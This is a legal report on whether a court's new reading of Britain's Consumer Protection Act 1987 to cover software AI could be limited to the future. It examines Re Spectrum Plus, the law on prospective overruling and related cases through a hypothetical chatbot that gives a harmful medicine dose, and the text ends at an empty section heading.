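# Should a New Reading of Liability Law Cover AI Systems Already Deployed? Re Spectrum Plus and Prospective-Only Rulings

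## How court rulings reach past events, and how product liability might reach AI

When a court decides a disputed point of law, its decision normally applies to past events as well as future ones. Lawyers call the effect on past events the retrospective effect of a judgment. It causes the most trouble when Parliament has not amended a law but a court decides that it covers something most people thought it did not. In this report, a "new reading" is a decision of this kind, and the "old understanding" is the view people held before it.

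Artificial intelligence is a likely subject for a new reading of liability law. Lawyers commonly think that Great Britain's 1987 law on defective products does not cover AI systems that consist only of software. A court could one day disagree. Developers, and anyone injured by systems released years earlier, would then want to know whether the decision covered those systems.

### Why a judgment reaches back

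Lord Nicholls explained why rulings reach past events in *National Westminster Bank Plc v Spectrum Plus Ltd and Others* (2005), known as Re Spectrum Plus, a decision of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Courts decide the legal consequences of past events. A judge finds out what happened, identifies the law, applies it to those facts and awards a remedy. A judge who changes the law while doing this therefore changes it for events that are already over.

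Through precedent, a ruling also affects people who were not part of the case. English courts treat a decision on a point of law as a guide to later cases, and lower courts must follow higher ones. Lord Burrows (2024), a serving justice, explains in his lecture *Precedent and Overruling in the UK Supreme Court* that the rule or principle behind the result binds later courts, not the mere fact that one side won. A ruling against one manufacturer can therefore settle the legal position of other manufacturers, including for things they did before the ruling.

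Lord Nicholls's illustration was the House of Lords' decision in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the best-known case in the English law of negligence. On 26 August 1928 May Donoghue drank a bottle of ginger beer. She said that it contained the decomposed remains of a snail, and that she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis. Because a friend had bought the bottle for her, Donoghue had no contract with anyone, so she sued the manufacturer, David Stevenson, for carelessness.

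On the old understanding of the law, Mrs Donoghue had no case. Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, relied on Winterbottom v Wright, in which a man hurt when a badly built carriage broke down lost his claim because he was not a party to its manufacture or sale. Lord Buckmaster thought that, as a general rule, a maker owed no duty to such people. He allowed exceptions for articles dangerous in themselves and for dangers the maker knew about, but neither covered ginger beer containing a snail that the maker did not know was there. Three of the five judges disagreed with his conclusion. Lord Atkin held that a manufacturer owes the consumer a duty of reasonable care if he sells a product meant to reach the consumer unchanged, with no reasonable chance of inspection on the way.

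The Lords gave that answer in May 1932, almost four years after Donoghue drank the ginger beer, and still applied it to Stevenson. As Lord Nicholls observed, the law "as generally understood" when Stevenson bottled and sold the drink may have been what the dissenters said it was, but this did not help him. The ruling also applied to other manufacturers whose cases came to court afterwards but arose from events before it.

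The Lords decided only that Stevenson would owe Donoghue a duty if her allegations were true, and sent the case back to Scotland without finding him liable. The old understanding was never unanimous, so Lord Nicholls was right to say "may have been". In George v Skivington, a court had allowed a claim over a harmful hairwash, and Lord Buckmaster remarked of this awkward precedent that "few cases can have lived so dangerously and lived so long".

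In a 1970 case about the compulsory purchase of land, Lord Reid said that if the Lords decided an existing rule was wrong, they had to decide that it always had been wrong, even though this meant many owners had already accepted too little compensation. But a new ruling does not revive a claim whose time limit has passed. *Prospective Overruling Unravelled* (Beswick, 2021), a law professor's attack on future-only rulings, treats such time limits as the proper restraint on retrospective effect.

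### Three ways for a court to change the law

A court overrules an earlier decision when it holds that the decision was wrong and is no longer law. Burrows gives the example of British Railways Board v Herrington (1972), in which a six-year-old boy had strayed onto a live electric railway line where the fence had been broken for months. In 1929 the House of Lords had held that occupiers of land owed trespassers no duty of care. In Herrington it overruled that decision and held that occupiers owed trespassers a limited duty. The Lords had claimed the freedom to depart from their own decisions only in 1966, in a Practice Statement where they also warned of the danger of "disturbing retrospectively" the basis of people's contracts, property settlements and tax arrangements.

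A court can also develop the common law, the law that judges have built up case by case, without overruling any of its own earlier decisions. Donoghue v Stevenson is an example, at least on Lord Atkin's account. He thought no earlier case had denied liability on facts like Donoghue's, and he drew a general principle from scattered decisions about particular relationships.

The remaining possibility, and the important one for AI, is that a court gives a statute no judge has yet interpreted "a different meaning from that commonly held", which Lord Nicholls noted sometimes happens. There is no earlier ruling to overrule, because the common understanding rests on the words of the statute and on what lawyers have told their clients about them. A court would be changing the law in this way if it held that the 1987 law covered a chatbot, whereas a judge who recognised a new duty of care on AI developers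 would be developing the common law. Either ruling would ordinarily have retrospective effect, as an overruling does.

### Rulings that apply only to the future

Some judges and scholars have proposed letting courts exempt past events from a ruling, a practice lawyers call prospective overruling. Beswick points out that the name is misleading, because every ruling applies to the future and lawyers use the term even when a court overrules nothing. A developer could therefore ask for such a ruling when a court interprets a statute for the first time.

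The technique comes in several forms, which the ginger beer case can illustrate. Suppose three more people had snails in their bottles, each from a different manufacturer. Baird fell ill in 1930 and had already filed a claim when the Lords ruled. Craig fell ill in 1931 but had not yet sued. Munro bought a bottle and fell ill in 1933, after the ruling.

| Form of ruling | Donoghue (party to the case) | Baird (claim already filed) | Craig (ill earlier, no claim yet) | Munro (ill after the ruling) |
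|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judgment | New rule | New rule | New rule | New rule |
| Pure prospective ruling | Old rule | Old rule | Old rule | New rule |
| Selective, parties only | New rule | Old rule | Old rule | New rule |
| Selective, parties and pending claims | New rule | New rule | Old rule | New rule |

Under a pure prospective ruling, the court would accept Donoghue's legal argument but decide her case under the old law, so she would lose. She might also have to pay legal costs, although Munro would benefit from the new rule. Lord Hope was the only judge willing to make such a ruling when the House of Lords abolished the rule that protected barristers from negligence claims over their work in court.

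A selective prospective ruling that benefits only the parties would remove the unfairness to Donoghue. A New Zealand judge, Justice Tipping, favoured such a ruling when his court abolished the same immunity there. But Baird and Craig suffered the same harm as Donoghue, and they would get the old rule only because her case reached the top court first. Extending the benefit to all pending claims would give Baird the new rule too. The Irish Supreme Court did this in Murphy v Attorney-General, where it struck down certain tax provisions and limited refunds to taxpayers who had already claimed. Beswick objects that anyone who hears a test case is coming will file a claim as a precaution. If Craig and everyone like her did so, the ruling would have nearly the same effect as an ordinary judgment.

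Lord Nicholls also mentioned a more radical variant, suggested by an adviser to the European Court of Justice, in which a ruling would take effect only after the state had had a reasonable opportunity to legislate. None of these forms was an established practice in the United Kingdom when he wrote. In Re Spectrum Plus, the Lords accepted that an exceptional case might justify a prospective ruling but declined to make one.

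### Negligence and the 1987 Act

Someone who is injured by an AI system and has no contract with its developer has two main routes to compensation. One is negligence, for which the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. Under Lord Atkin's test, a person owes a duty to anyone they ought to have had in mind as someone their conduct would closely and directly affect. Failure to take reasonable care is often expensive to prove, because the claimant has to show, perhaps, that the developer skipped a test a careful developer would have run, and the developer will hold most of the evidence.

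The other route is strict product liability under Part 1 of the *Consumer Protection Act 1987*. The claimant need not prove fault, only that a defect in a product caused damage. The producer then has to pay unless it can establish a defence.

The Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity", including a component of something larger. Its definition of goods includes substances, growing crops, things attached to land, ships, aircraft and vehicles, but does not mention software. The producer is normally the manufacturer, but a business that puts its own brand on the product, or imports it into the United Kingdom to supply it commercially, is liable in the same way. An ordinary shop is liable only if it fails to tell the injured person, on request and within a reasonable time, who made the product or supplied it to the shop.

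A product has a defect if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The court considers how the producer marketed the product, what instructions and warnings came with it, what people might reasonably do with it, and when the producer supplied it. Supply includes selling, hiring out, lending and giving away, so a free product can qualify. Damage means death, personal injury, or loss of or damage to property, but the property must be for private use and the award for it must exceed £275. The Act therefore doesn't compensate a company that loses a contract because of a chatbot's mistake.

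Strict liability has limits. A producer is not liable if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, or if scientific and technical knowledge at that time would not have allowed a producer of such products to discover the defect. But the producer cannot use its terms and conditions to exclude liability to the person injured.

### How a court might read the Act to cover a chatbot

Suppose a company called Larkspur releases a free chatbot in 2025 and advertises it as a helper for busy parents. In 2026 a father asks it how much paracetamol to give his daughter. The answer is several times the safe dose, and the child suffers liver damage. The family sues Larkspur under the Act, and in 2028 the case reaches an appeal court.

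Much of this is straightforward. Liver damage is personal injury, Larkspur made the chatbot, and, given the advertising, a judge could well find that parents were entitled to expect safer answers about medicine. It is harder to say whether the chatbot counts as "goods" and whether there was a "supply" of it.

The family's barrister would stress that the statutory definition of "goods" "includes" various things, which suggests that the list is not complete. The barrister would add that Parliament also put electricity in the Act, so it cannot have meant to confine strict liability to things one can pick up. Larkspur would reply that Parliament had to name electricity separately because "goods" on its own means physical objects, and that it never named software.

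The argument over "supply" would be just as close. Larkspur's model runs on the company's own servers, and the father only sent it a question. Under the Act, paying to travel in a vehicle does not by itself count as being supplied with the vehicle, and Larkspur would argue that a chatbot user is like a bus passenger. The family could reply that this exception covers only ships, aircraft and motor vehicles, and that Parliament would have had little reason to write it if access to a thing could never count as supply.

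If the family won on both points, the court would be adopting a new reading of the law. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, addressed AI harms in July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports the taskforce's view that purely software AI is unlikely to count as goods. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, would rather change the statute. Its *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes defining "product" to include AI systems and "supply" to include downloads. Such an amendment can come with a start date, which a judgment ordinarily lacks.

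So the appeal court in 2028 would have to decide whether its reading applied to a chatbot that Larkspur released in 2025. Normally it would apply, the family would recover compensation, and other families still within the time limit could sue other developers over chatbots released around the same time. Larkspur would ask the court to limit the reading to chatbots released after the judgment. If the court agreed, it would still have to decide how to treat a child harmed in 2029 by the 2025 version, since the release came before the ruling and the injury after it.

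## What the House of Lords decided in Re Spectrum Plus

If Larkspur asked a court not to apply its ruling to chatbots already released, it would be making much the same request that a bank made in Re Spectrum Plus. A small manufacturer had collapsed, and its bank and the tax authorities each wanted to be paid first from the money its customers owed. The bank had based its loan documents on a 1979 judgment. It asked the House of Lords, if they overruled that judgment, to do so only for the future.

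### Why it mattered whether a charge was fixed or floating

A bank that lends to a company often takes a "charge" as security, which is a right to have the loan repaid out of particular property that the company still owns. Hanlon and Heywood (2006), in *Spectrum Plus And Book Debts*, explain that a fixed charge covers an identifiable asset, typically land or heavy machinery, which the company then cannot sell without the bank's consent. A floating charge covers a changing pool of assets, such as stock or raw materials, which the company can keep using and selling in the ordinary course of business until an event such as default or liquidation.

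The difference matters most when the company cannot pay all its creditors. A lender with a fixed charge takes the proceeds of the asset, less the cost of selling it. A lender with a floating charge is paid only after the costs of the insolvency and the "preferential creditors", to whom Parliament has given priority. When Spectrum collapsed, these were mainly the tax authorities and employees with unpaid wages. The priority dates from 1897, when lenders with floating charges could "sweep off everything" and leave the workforce with nothing.

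Suppose a failed company owes its bank £150,000 and its preferential creditors £20,000, and its only remaining asset is the £100,000 its customers owe it. Ignoring costs, a bank with a fixed charge over those debts takes the whole £100,000. If the charge is floating, the preferential creditors take their £20,000 first and the bank gets £80,000.

A company's book debts are the sums its customers owe it. They are often its largest asset, and a service business may have little else to offer a lender. But they don't suit a fixed charge, because a company normally needs to spend the money as soon as its customers pay. Hanlon and Heywood say the banks wanted "the best of both worlds", with the priority of a fixed charge on loans to companies that could still use their cash as if the charge were floating.

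### Siebe Gorman and the doubts about it

In 1979 a High Court judge, Mr Justice Slade, seemed to give them that in Siebe Gorman & Co Ltd v Barclays Bank Ltd. Barclays' debenture, the document that recorded the debt and the security for it, stopped the company from selling its book debts and required it to pay the money it collected into its account at Barclays. The debenture did not expressly limit withdrawals, but Slade thought it implied that the company needed the bank's consent to draw on the account, even when the account was in credit. He therefore held that the charge was fixed. He added that if the company had been free to use the money, he "would have been inclined" to call the charge floating.

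Banks used this form of debenture for the next 25 years, although its success had depended on an unwritten restriction. Other judges soon reached decisions that were hard to reconcile with Slade's. In Re Brightlife, in the mid-1980s, Mr Justice Hoffmann held that a charge was floating, whatever the document called it, because the company could pay the money it collected into its bank account and spend it. He distinguished Siebe Gorman because the lender in that case was a bank and held the account itself. In 1994 a New Zealand judge held that the charge was floating in a debenture whose terms he thought were, for practical purposes, the same as Barclays'.

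The English Court of Appeal went the other way that year in New Bullas. The lender's draftsman had tried a new arrangement, with a fixed charge on each debt until the customer paid it and a floating charge on the money afterwards. In the High Court, Mr Justice Knox rejected this, saying that if a transaction is a cow, the parties cannot turn it into a horse "by using equine terminology". The Court of Appeal reversed his decision, holding that the parties were free to make whatever bargain they liked.

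The most serious challenge came from the Privy Council, a court in London that then heard final appeals from New Zealand. In Agnew v Commissioner of Inland Revenue (2001), also known as Re Brumark, Lord Millett said a court should first work out what rights the parties had given each other over the book debts. It should then decide for itself whether those rights amounted to a fixed or a floating charge, since the parties' label was not conclusive. If the company could collect the money and use it without the lender's consent, the charge was floating. A clause requiring a blocked account would not make the charge fixed if the parties did not operate the account as blocked.

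Lord Millett said that New Bullas was wrong. He did not say the same of Siebe Gorman, but pointed out how little explanation Slade had given on the central issue. Privy Council decisions do not strictly bind English courts, so after 2001 English lawyers had one line of authority that favoured the banks and a newer, more fully reasoned decision against them. Liquidators did not know whom to pay. Hanlon and Heywood cite a newspaper report from April 2005 that hundreds of insolvencies had stalled because of the uncertainty, and *Why Spectrum Plus is bad news*, written after the Lords ruled, gives an estimate of more than 550 affected.

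### Spectrum's overdraft

Spectrum Plus Ltd made dyes and other chemicals for the paint industry. National Westminster Bank gave it an overdraft facility of £250,000, and Spectrum signed a debenture that followed the Siebe Gorman model in all important respects. The bank advanced £200,000, according to Maitland Chambers' summary of the High Court case, and the account was never in credit. In 2001 Spectrum went into voluntary liquidation, owing £16,136 to preferential creditors, mostly the Crown. The dispute went to the country's highest court despite the small sum because it was a test case for other insolvencies.

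In 2004 the head of the High Court's Chancery Division, Sir Andrew Morritt, applied Lord Millett's test. He found that Spectrum could freely use the money in the account as long as it kept to the terms of its overdraft. He concluded that the charge was floating and that Siebe Gorman had been wrongly decided.

The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Phillips thought that he had to follow New Bullas, a decision of his own court, over one from the Privy Council. He also thought that, even without New Bullas, the bank had enough control for the charge to be fixed. When Spectrum paid in a customer's cheque, the money became the bank's and reduced the overdraft, and when Spectrum drew on the account again, it was borrowing more. Lord Phillips also said that even if Siebe Gorman had been wrong in 1979, banks had used the wording for so long that it had acquired, by "customary usage", the meaning Slade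 gave it. This reasoning would have protected the banks' reliance without a prospective-only ruling.

Seven Law Lords, two more than usual, heard the appeal in April 2005 and gave judgment on 30 June. They unanimously restored Morritt's decision. Spectrum's contractual right to draw out as much as it paid in was "wholly destructive" of the argument for a fixed charge. The Lords overruled both Siebe Gorman and New Bullas. Lord Hope listed several arrangements that would still create a fixed charge over book debts, such as paying the proceeds into a genuinely blocked account. Banks could therefore protect themselves in future loans, but the problem of the loans they had already made remained.

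### The bank's fallback argument

The bank had a fallback argument, which Lord Nicholls called "a second string to its bow". It submitted that if Siebe Gorman was wrong, the Lords should overrule it only for the future and keep applying it to every transaction entered into before the judgment. Those transactions included Spectrum's own debenture, so the bank would still collect the money even if it lost on the law. The bank's proposed cut-off depended on when the loan was made, not when the borrower collapsed. A debenture signed in May 2005 would therefore have kept its priority under the old understanding even if the company failed ten years later.

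The Crown was willing to assume that the Lords might have the power to make a prospective-only ruling, so nobody in court was arguing that they did not. The judges therefore invited the Attorney General to appoint a barrister to make that argument, and Mr Glick QC took on the job at very short notice.

Glick had plenty of support in earlier judgments. Besides Lord Reid's remark that an overruled decision must always have been wrong, there was Lord Wilberforce's statement in 1973 that the House could not change the law for the future only "without yet further innovation". In Kleinwort Benson v Lincoln City Council, where a bank wanted back money it had paid under contracts that a later judgment showed to be void, Lord Goff said that prospective overruling "has no place in our legal system".

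Other judges had been more open to the idea. In 1972 Lord Diplock said that it deserved consideration. Lord Simon agreed in the same case, but he preferred Parliament to create the power, because informed lawyers probably thought the House did not have it. The question came up again in the case of Michelle Evans, a prisoner who was held too long. Her prison governor had calculated her release date in the way the courts then required, but the courts later changed their minds. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Woolf thought that prospective overruling had much to commend it. When the case reached the Lords in 2000, Lord Slynn, who had sat on the European Court of Justice, could imagine situations in which a future-only ruling would be desirable and do no injustice. Lord Hobhouse thought such a ruling would deny the courts' constitutional role. The House left the point open, as it did when Lord Hope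 alone favoured a future-only ruling on barristers' immunity.

Foreign courts were also divided on future-only rulings. *Retroactivity and Restraint*, an American article that compares the two systems, reports that the US Supreme Court rejected such rulings on federal law in Harper because it considered them contrary to the judicial function and inherently inequitable. Most American state courts have continued to make them. India's Supreme Court adopted the technique in 1967 and was, Beswick says, the first top court in the Commonwealth to do so.

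### "Never say never"

Lord Nicholls gave the leading opinion on the fallback argument. He acknowledged that the ordinary retrospective effect of a ruling could be "disruptive and seemingly unfair", because people arrange their affairs around their understanding of the law.

He then considered the objections to prospective rulings. The constitutional objection is that a judge who announces a rule for the future but does not apply it to the people in court is legislating. Parliament can choose when a new rule starts because making rules is its job, whereas a court makes them only in the course of deciding a case. Prospective rulings can also be unfair, as the ginger beer example showed. If the new rule does not apply to Donoghue, she gets nothing for winning the argument, and if the court makes an exception for her, she does better than Baird and Craig.

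Lord Nicholls thought these objections justified the ordinary rule, but not in every conceivable case. He pointed out that judges had been making law for centuries and were responsible for keeping the common law "abreast of current social conditions and expectations". An old theory holds that judges only ever declare what the law has always been. Lord Nicholls accepted that this describes what happens when a court overrules a decision that was wrong from the start. The theory is much less convincing when judges change a rule because society has changed, since it is then harder to say that a retrospective ruling simply applies the law as it always was.

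He also thought that courts exist to administer justice fairly and in accordance with the law. If retrospective effect would defeat that purpose in an extreme case, a court with no way to avoid it would be badly equipped. He wrote that rigidity in a legal system was "a sign of weakness, not strength", and that "never say never" was a wise precept for judges. Lord Hope reached the same conclusion on different grounds. He reasoned that the House, as the final court, could define the limits of its own jurisdiction and had an inherent power to do whatever was necessary in the interests of justice.

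Lord Nicholls set a very high threshold. A decision on the point of law would have to be unavoidable, and it would have to have "such gravely unfair and disruptive consequences for past transactions or happenings" that the House was compelled to depart from the normal rule. He said that this would happen "altogether exceptionally", if at all.

The word "happenings" is broad enough to include accidents and injuries as well as contracts, so the test does not exclude a case like that of the family suing Larkspur. But he did not say how many people a ruling must affect, or how badly, or whether a court should weigh the harm to those who relied on the old understanding against the harm to those who would benefit from the new one. Addy, who was junior counsel for the Crown in the case, noted in *Fixed and Floating Charges over Book Debts* (2006) that the judges had given no guidance on when an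 exceptional case might arise.

### Why the banks fell short

Lord Nicholls thought the bank's case was "miles away" from the exceptional category. He accepted that the banks had relied on Siebe Gorman "to some extent" in drafting their standard forms. But he called banks "sophisticated operators" and saw no reason to suppose that the decision had "lulled them into a false sense of security". Siebe Gorman was the decision of a single High Court judge, and it "cannot have been regarded as definitively settling the law".

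His reasoning concerned constructive reliance, meaning what a well-advised bank ought to have understood. In the passage rejecting the bank's argument, he did not refer to evidence of what bankers actually believed, or of how much less they would have lent if they had expected to lose. General use of the first-instance decision for 25 years did not make up for the court's low rank, because a higher court could overrule it at any time and a lender's lawyers would have known this. They would also have known about Re Brightlife and, for loans made after June 2001, about Agnew. AI developers hoping to rely on the old understanding of the 1987 Act would have to explain why it was any firmer than that decision, given that no court has endorsed it.

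A&L Goodbody's *Banking Case Law* (2005), a note by an Irish law firm, reports that the Lords also counted the effect on preferential creditors as a reason to reject the bank's proposal. A future-only ruling would have kept these creditors behind the banks in every insolvency involving an existing debenture, including the hundreds that were stalled. They included the tax authorities, which could perhaps have absorbed the loss, but also employees with unpaid wages.

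Hanlon and Heywood expected that, after the refusal, many banks would find their security was worth less than they had supposed and would renegotiate with their customers. They thought that borrowing might become more expensive for small companies and that banks might ask directors for more personal guarantees. They also noted that liquidators had already closed many insolvencies after relying on Siebe Gorman to pay the banks first. Some preferential creditors might now sue for what they should have received, although time limits could stop them. The banks had some relief because Parliament had already removed the Crown from the list of preferential creditors in the Enterprise Act 2002.

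### The disagreement over statutes

The other six judges agreed with Lord Nicholls that the House could make a future-only ruling in an appropriate case. Addy describes this as the first time in English legal history that the Law Lords had collectively accepted such a power. The judges disagreed about how far the power went. Lord Nicholls thought it covered any issue of law, "whether common law or statute law", and Lord Hope and Lord Walker supported his view. Lord Steyn and Lord Scott would not extend it to rulings on the meaning of a statute.

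There is a sound constitutional reason to treat statutes differently from the common law. A court developing the common law replaces one judge-made rule with another, but when it interprets an Act, Parliament made the rule and set the date it came into force. If a court held that "goods" in the Consumer Protection Act includes software, but only from 2028, it would be refusing to apply to earlier years what it had just held to be the law Parliament made. A summary in Estates Gazette's *Tension in the court* (2005) drew a similar lesson from the case, that courts should rarely confine the meaning of a statute to the future.

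On the other hand, an unexpected ruling can hurt people who relied on a common reading of a statute just as much as those who relied on a common law rule. If the power exists to prevent grave injustice, it is not obvious why the source of the law should matter so much. Statute and common law are also hard to separate, as they were in Spectrum. Judges had worked out what a floating charge was, but the Insolvency Act 1986 gave preferential creditors priority over one. Lord Scott thought that courts should define a floating charge with the purpose of that legislation in mind.

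This is probably the most important disagreement in the case for AI developers. A decision that the 1987 Act covers a chatbot would be an interpretation of a statute, so Larkspur would have to persuade the court to prefer Lord Nicholls to Lord Steyn and Lord Scott before it could argue that its own case was exceptional. A developer facing a new duty of care in negligence would not have to do this, because negligence is common law.

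### What later courts have to follow

A court's decision binds later courts only on the points necessary to the result. Anything else in a judgment is *obiter dicta*, or things said by the way, which later judges may find persuasive but can depart from. To decide the appeal, the Lords had to hold that Spectrum's debenture created a floating charge and that Siebe Gorman was wrong. They also had to reject the bank's fallback argument, but they could do so by saying only that, even if the power existed, the bank's case came nowhere near justifying its use.

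The statements accepting the power to make prospective-only rulings were therefore not necessary to the decision. The bank would still have lost if the Lords had agreed with Glick that no such power existed. Their remarks about statutes, on either side, were also unnecessary to the decision. All these remarks still carry more weight than most of their kind, because seven judges made them after hearing argument from both sides. But the Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, could decide that it has no such power without overruling Re Spectrum Plus.

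Lord Nicholls also spoke of the House acting "as the country's supreme court". He did not suggest that a High Court judge could do the same. If Larkspur lost in the High Court or the Court of Appeal, it would probably need to take its case to the Supreme Court to have any realistic chance of a future-only ruling.

### The record since 2005

No UK court appears to have made a prospective-only ruling in a civil claim since Re Spectrum Plus. *Retroactivity and Restraint* makes the broader claim that an English court "has never decided a case prospectively". *What happens when Supreme Court changes its mind*, a guide by the law firm Mills & Reeve, advises that the Supreme Court would have to say so "in terms" if it wanted to limit a ruling in this way. If the court does not say so, the ruling applies retrospectively as usual.

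Parliament has created such a power for one type of case. The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 allows judges to limit the retrospective effect of orders quashing unlawful decisions by public bodies. Beswick described a 2021 government bill under which courts would presume that these orders did not affect the past, but Parliament dropped that presumption. The power does not apply to an injured person's claim against a company.

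The UK Supreme Court probably came closest to the question in a civil claim in *Test Claimants in the Franked Investment Income Group Litigation and others* (2020), usually called FII. British American Tobacco and other companies wanted the return of tax that the UK had charged in breach of European law, in some cases as far back as 1973. They would normally have had six years to sue, but for claims based on a mistake, time starts to run only when the claimant discovers the mistake or could reasonably have done so. The House of Lords had held in 2006 that nobody could discover a mistake of law until a court had finally ruled on the point. The Supreme Court overruled that decision and held that time starts once a claimant could have known that it had a worthwhile claim.

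Nineteen claimants asked the court to keep the old rule for them and apply the new one to everyone else, a kind of selective prospective ruling in reverse. They had a respectable argument, because the tax authority had accepted for years that their claims were in time and gave no sign until 2016 that it might attack the earlier decisions. The court refused. It said that if the earlier decisions were wrong, the claims were to that extent "based on an incorrect understanding of the law", and justice did not require the court to uphold them. It noted that British American Tobacco and the other claimants in the group would still have claims worth between £80 million and £130 million, by the tax authority's estimate. It also suggested that if the authority's change of position had caused some of them to waste money on the litigation, an adjustment to the legal costs might put that right.

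Lord Briggs and Lord Sales, who disagreed with the majority on part of the case, cited Re Spectrum Plus to show how often higher courts overturn what people had taken to be the law, "with little scope for considering the risks" to settled transactions. They also gave Siebe Gorman as an example of a first-instance decision that was thought to have settled the law. Lord Nicholls had said that nobody could have regarded it as doing so definitively. If the two later judges were right about how lawyers saw it, the banks' reliance on it was more reasonable than Lord Nicholls allowed, yet the banks still received no protection.

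Beswick cites FII as support for the view that a future-only ruling would be exceptional. The cited passages rest on the ordinary rule that a court applies a corrected view of the law to past events, and they do not cover what might justify an exception. Lord Briggs and Lord Sales mentioned one limit that would matter in an AI case. The extra time for mistakes helps people who want their money back, but someone who can sue for negligence for the first time because the law has changed "must bring their claim within the primary limitation period".

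In July 2026 the Supreme Court considered a follow-up case, *AXA Insurance UK PLC and another v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (2026). AXA's tax claim was part of a group litigation, in which the court's ruling on a test case binds the other claims unless the court orders otherwise. AXA argued that the tax authority should remain bound by that ruling even though later decisions had shown part of it to be wrong. Solicitors Journal's *AXA Insurance v HMRC* reports that the court refused to make the authority pay tens of millions of pounds on a legal basis now known to be wrong. The court also applied the 2020 ruling on time limits to AXA's claim, which was already under way when the law changed. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but cautioned that a later change in the law should not by itself undo a ruling that had bound the whole group.

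## The case for applying a new reading to systems already deployed

Under the ordinary rule, Larkspur would have to compensate the family. It could fairly object that in 2025 no court had said the Act covered chatbots. Beswick gives the fullest answer to that objection, arguing that the values people usually cite in favour of future-only rulings, such as stability and equality, support the ordinary rule.

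### The dispute comes first

Judges both decide cases and determine the law, and Beswick puts deciding cases first. To settle a dispute, a court has to say what the law was when the dispute arose. If the court held that the Act covers chatbots but dismissed the family's claim under the reading it had just rejected, it would have announced a rule it did not need in order to decide the case. In 1997 the High Court of Australia called it "a perversion of judicial power" to keep an admittedly mistaken rule in force.

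Having to apply a new rule to the people in court also restrains judges, because they need to find support for it in existing law. In Final Note, a case about contracts under seal, the Supreme Court of Canada refused to abolish an old rule that critics called anachronistic. Unlike the Lords in Re Spectrum Plus, the court found no conflicting appellate decisions on the point.

Beswick fears that judges would change the law more freely if they could ignore the effect on the past, and that more people would then go to court to ask for changes. Andrew Nicol, who defended future-only rulings in a 1976 article, denied that judges would "indulge in a legislative field day". Beswick admits that the evidence so far favours Nicol, since UK judges have yet to use the technique. But even an unused power gives losing parties false hope. Any developer that lost the argument over "goods" would have a reason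 to argue next about the date from which the ruling should apply.

### What the Act meant in 2025

Because the family's claim rests on a statute, they could also rely on Lord Scott's view that a court should not limit its reading of a statute to the future. They could then argue that the Act had always given them the right they are claiming.

The argument is weaker if the meaning of a word can change. Judges sometimes have to apply an old statute to things its drafters could not have imagined, and Larkspur might say that software became "goods" only as people grew used to buying and relying on it. But to escape liability, Larkspur would have to show that the change happened after the father asked his question in 2026. A maker of 1990s accounting software could make that kind of claim more plausibly than a company that released a chatbot three years before the judgment.

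### Same injury, different day

Suppose the chatbot gives two fathers the same dangerous advice, one on the day before the judgment and one on the day after. If the court has limited its new reading to injuries after the judgment, only the second father's child can claim under strict liability. Beswick uses a similar pair of claimants and points out that they may have known nothing about the law when they were hurt. Lord Mackay, a former Lord Chancellor, called the timing of a judgment "entirely fortuitous".

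Nicol answers that the two cases differ because relying on the old rule was reasonable before the judgment and unreasonable after it. That distinguishes the developer's position on Monday from its position on Wednesday, but it gives the first child no reason to accept less.

Still, equality alone cannot settle the matter. The start dates Parliament sets for liability laws also separate people who were hurt a day apart, and so do limitation periods, the time limits for bringing a claim. Beswick would leave start dates to Parliament and defends limitation periods as a fair test of diligence. *Retroactive Adjudication* (2020), Beswick's longer article on American law, invokes the maxim that equity helps "the vigilant, not those who sleep on their rights", but a child poisoned in 2026 has not neglected any rights.

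The family would also have spent two years and a lot of money persuading the courts that the Act covers chatbots. If a pure prospective ruling gave them nothing for it, fewer people would bring such cases. Supporters of these rulings have replied that insurers, banks and other regular litigants would still sue to get a better rule for next time, and that claimants will not expect such a ruling if they are rare. Nicol also suggested a state fund to pay the costs of claimants who win on the law but receive no compensation. But a family with one injured child, unlike a regular litigant, has little reason to sue for a better rule next time, and the fund doesn't exist. The point about rarity is stronger, although it would do little to reassure the second or third family to sue an AI developer if the first had already lost its compensation this way.

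### How often change comes as a surprise

People who favour future-only rulings often think of the law as fixed until a judgment changes it. A developer in 2025, for example, cannot obey a judgment from 2028. Two supporters of such rulings, Philip Joseph and Jesse Wall, cite the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that "All laws should be prospective, open, and clear".

Beswick thinks it is wrong to picture such rulings as a surprise, because a rule that reaches a top court is usually already in doubt. Lord Devlin, a former Law Lord, wrote in 1976 that a judge-made change "rarely comes out of a blue sky". Judges tend to criticise a rule in passing before any court abandons it. Raz agreed, although Joseph and Wall cite him for the opposing view. He thought that in this period the law is formally settled "but people are put on notice not to rely on it". They avoid the surprise but face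 uncertainty until a court rules.

Beswick's best evidence is a run of English cases about getting back money paid by mistake, mostly tax.

| Case | What the court decided | Who gained |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinwort Benson (1998) | People who paid because of a mistake about the law can recover the money, with extra time to sue | Claimants |
| Deutsche Morgan Grenfell (2006) | This includes tax, and time does not start until a court finally settles the point | Claimants |
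| Sempra Metals (2007) | The repayment carries compound interest | Claimants |
| Prudential (2018) | Sempra was wrong, and claimants get only simple interest | Tax authority |
| FII (2020) | The 2006 rule on time was wrong, and time can start earlier | Tax authority |

Claimants who won the argument would have received no relief if the courts had applied all five decisions only to the future. If the courts had limited just the two decisions that overruled earlier cases, claimants would have collected vast sums under rules the Supreme Court had just called mistaken. Burrows, who worked on Prudential as a barrister for the tax authority, says the decision saved the authority around £4–5 billion.

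The highest court made the same kind of claim far more valuable in 2007 and far less valuable eleven years later, with retrospective effect both times. This shows that even a recent ruling from that court can be unreliable, but it also suggests that the ordinary rule does not provide much stability.

Devlin was also writing about judge-made rules that later judges had chances to criticise. If few software cases reach court under the 1987 Act, judges will have few chances to cast doubt on the common reading. Any warning to AI developers would then have to come mostly from elsewhere, such as academic articles or official consultations. Beswick separately doubts whether courts can tell who relied on an old rule.

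### Courts that applied new rules to old injuries

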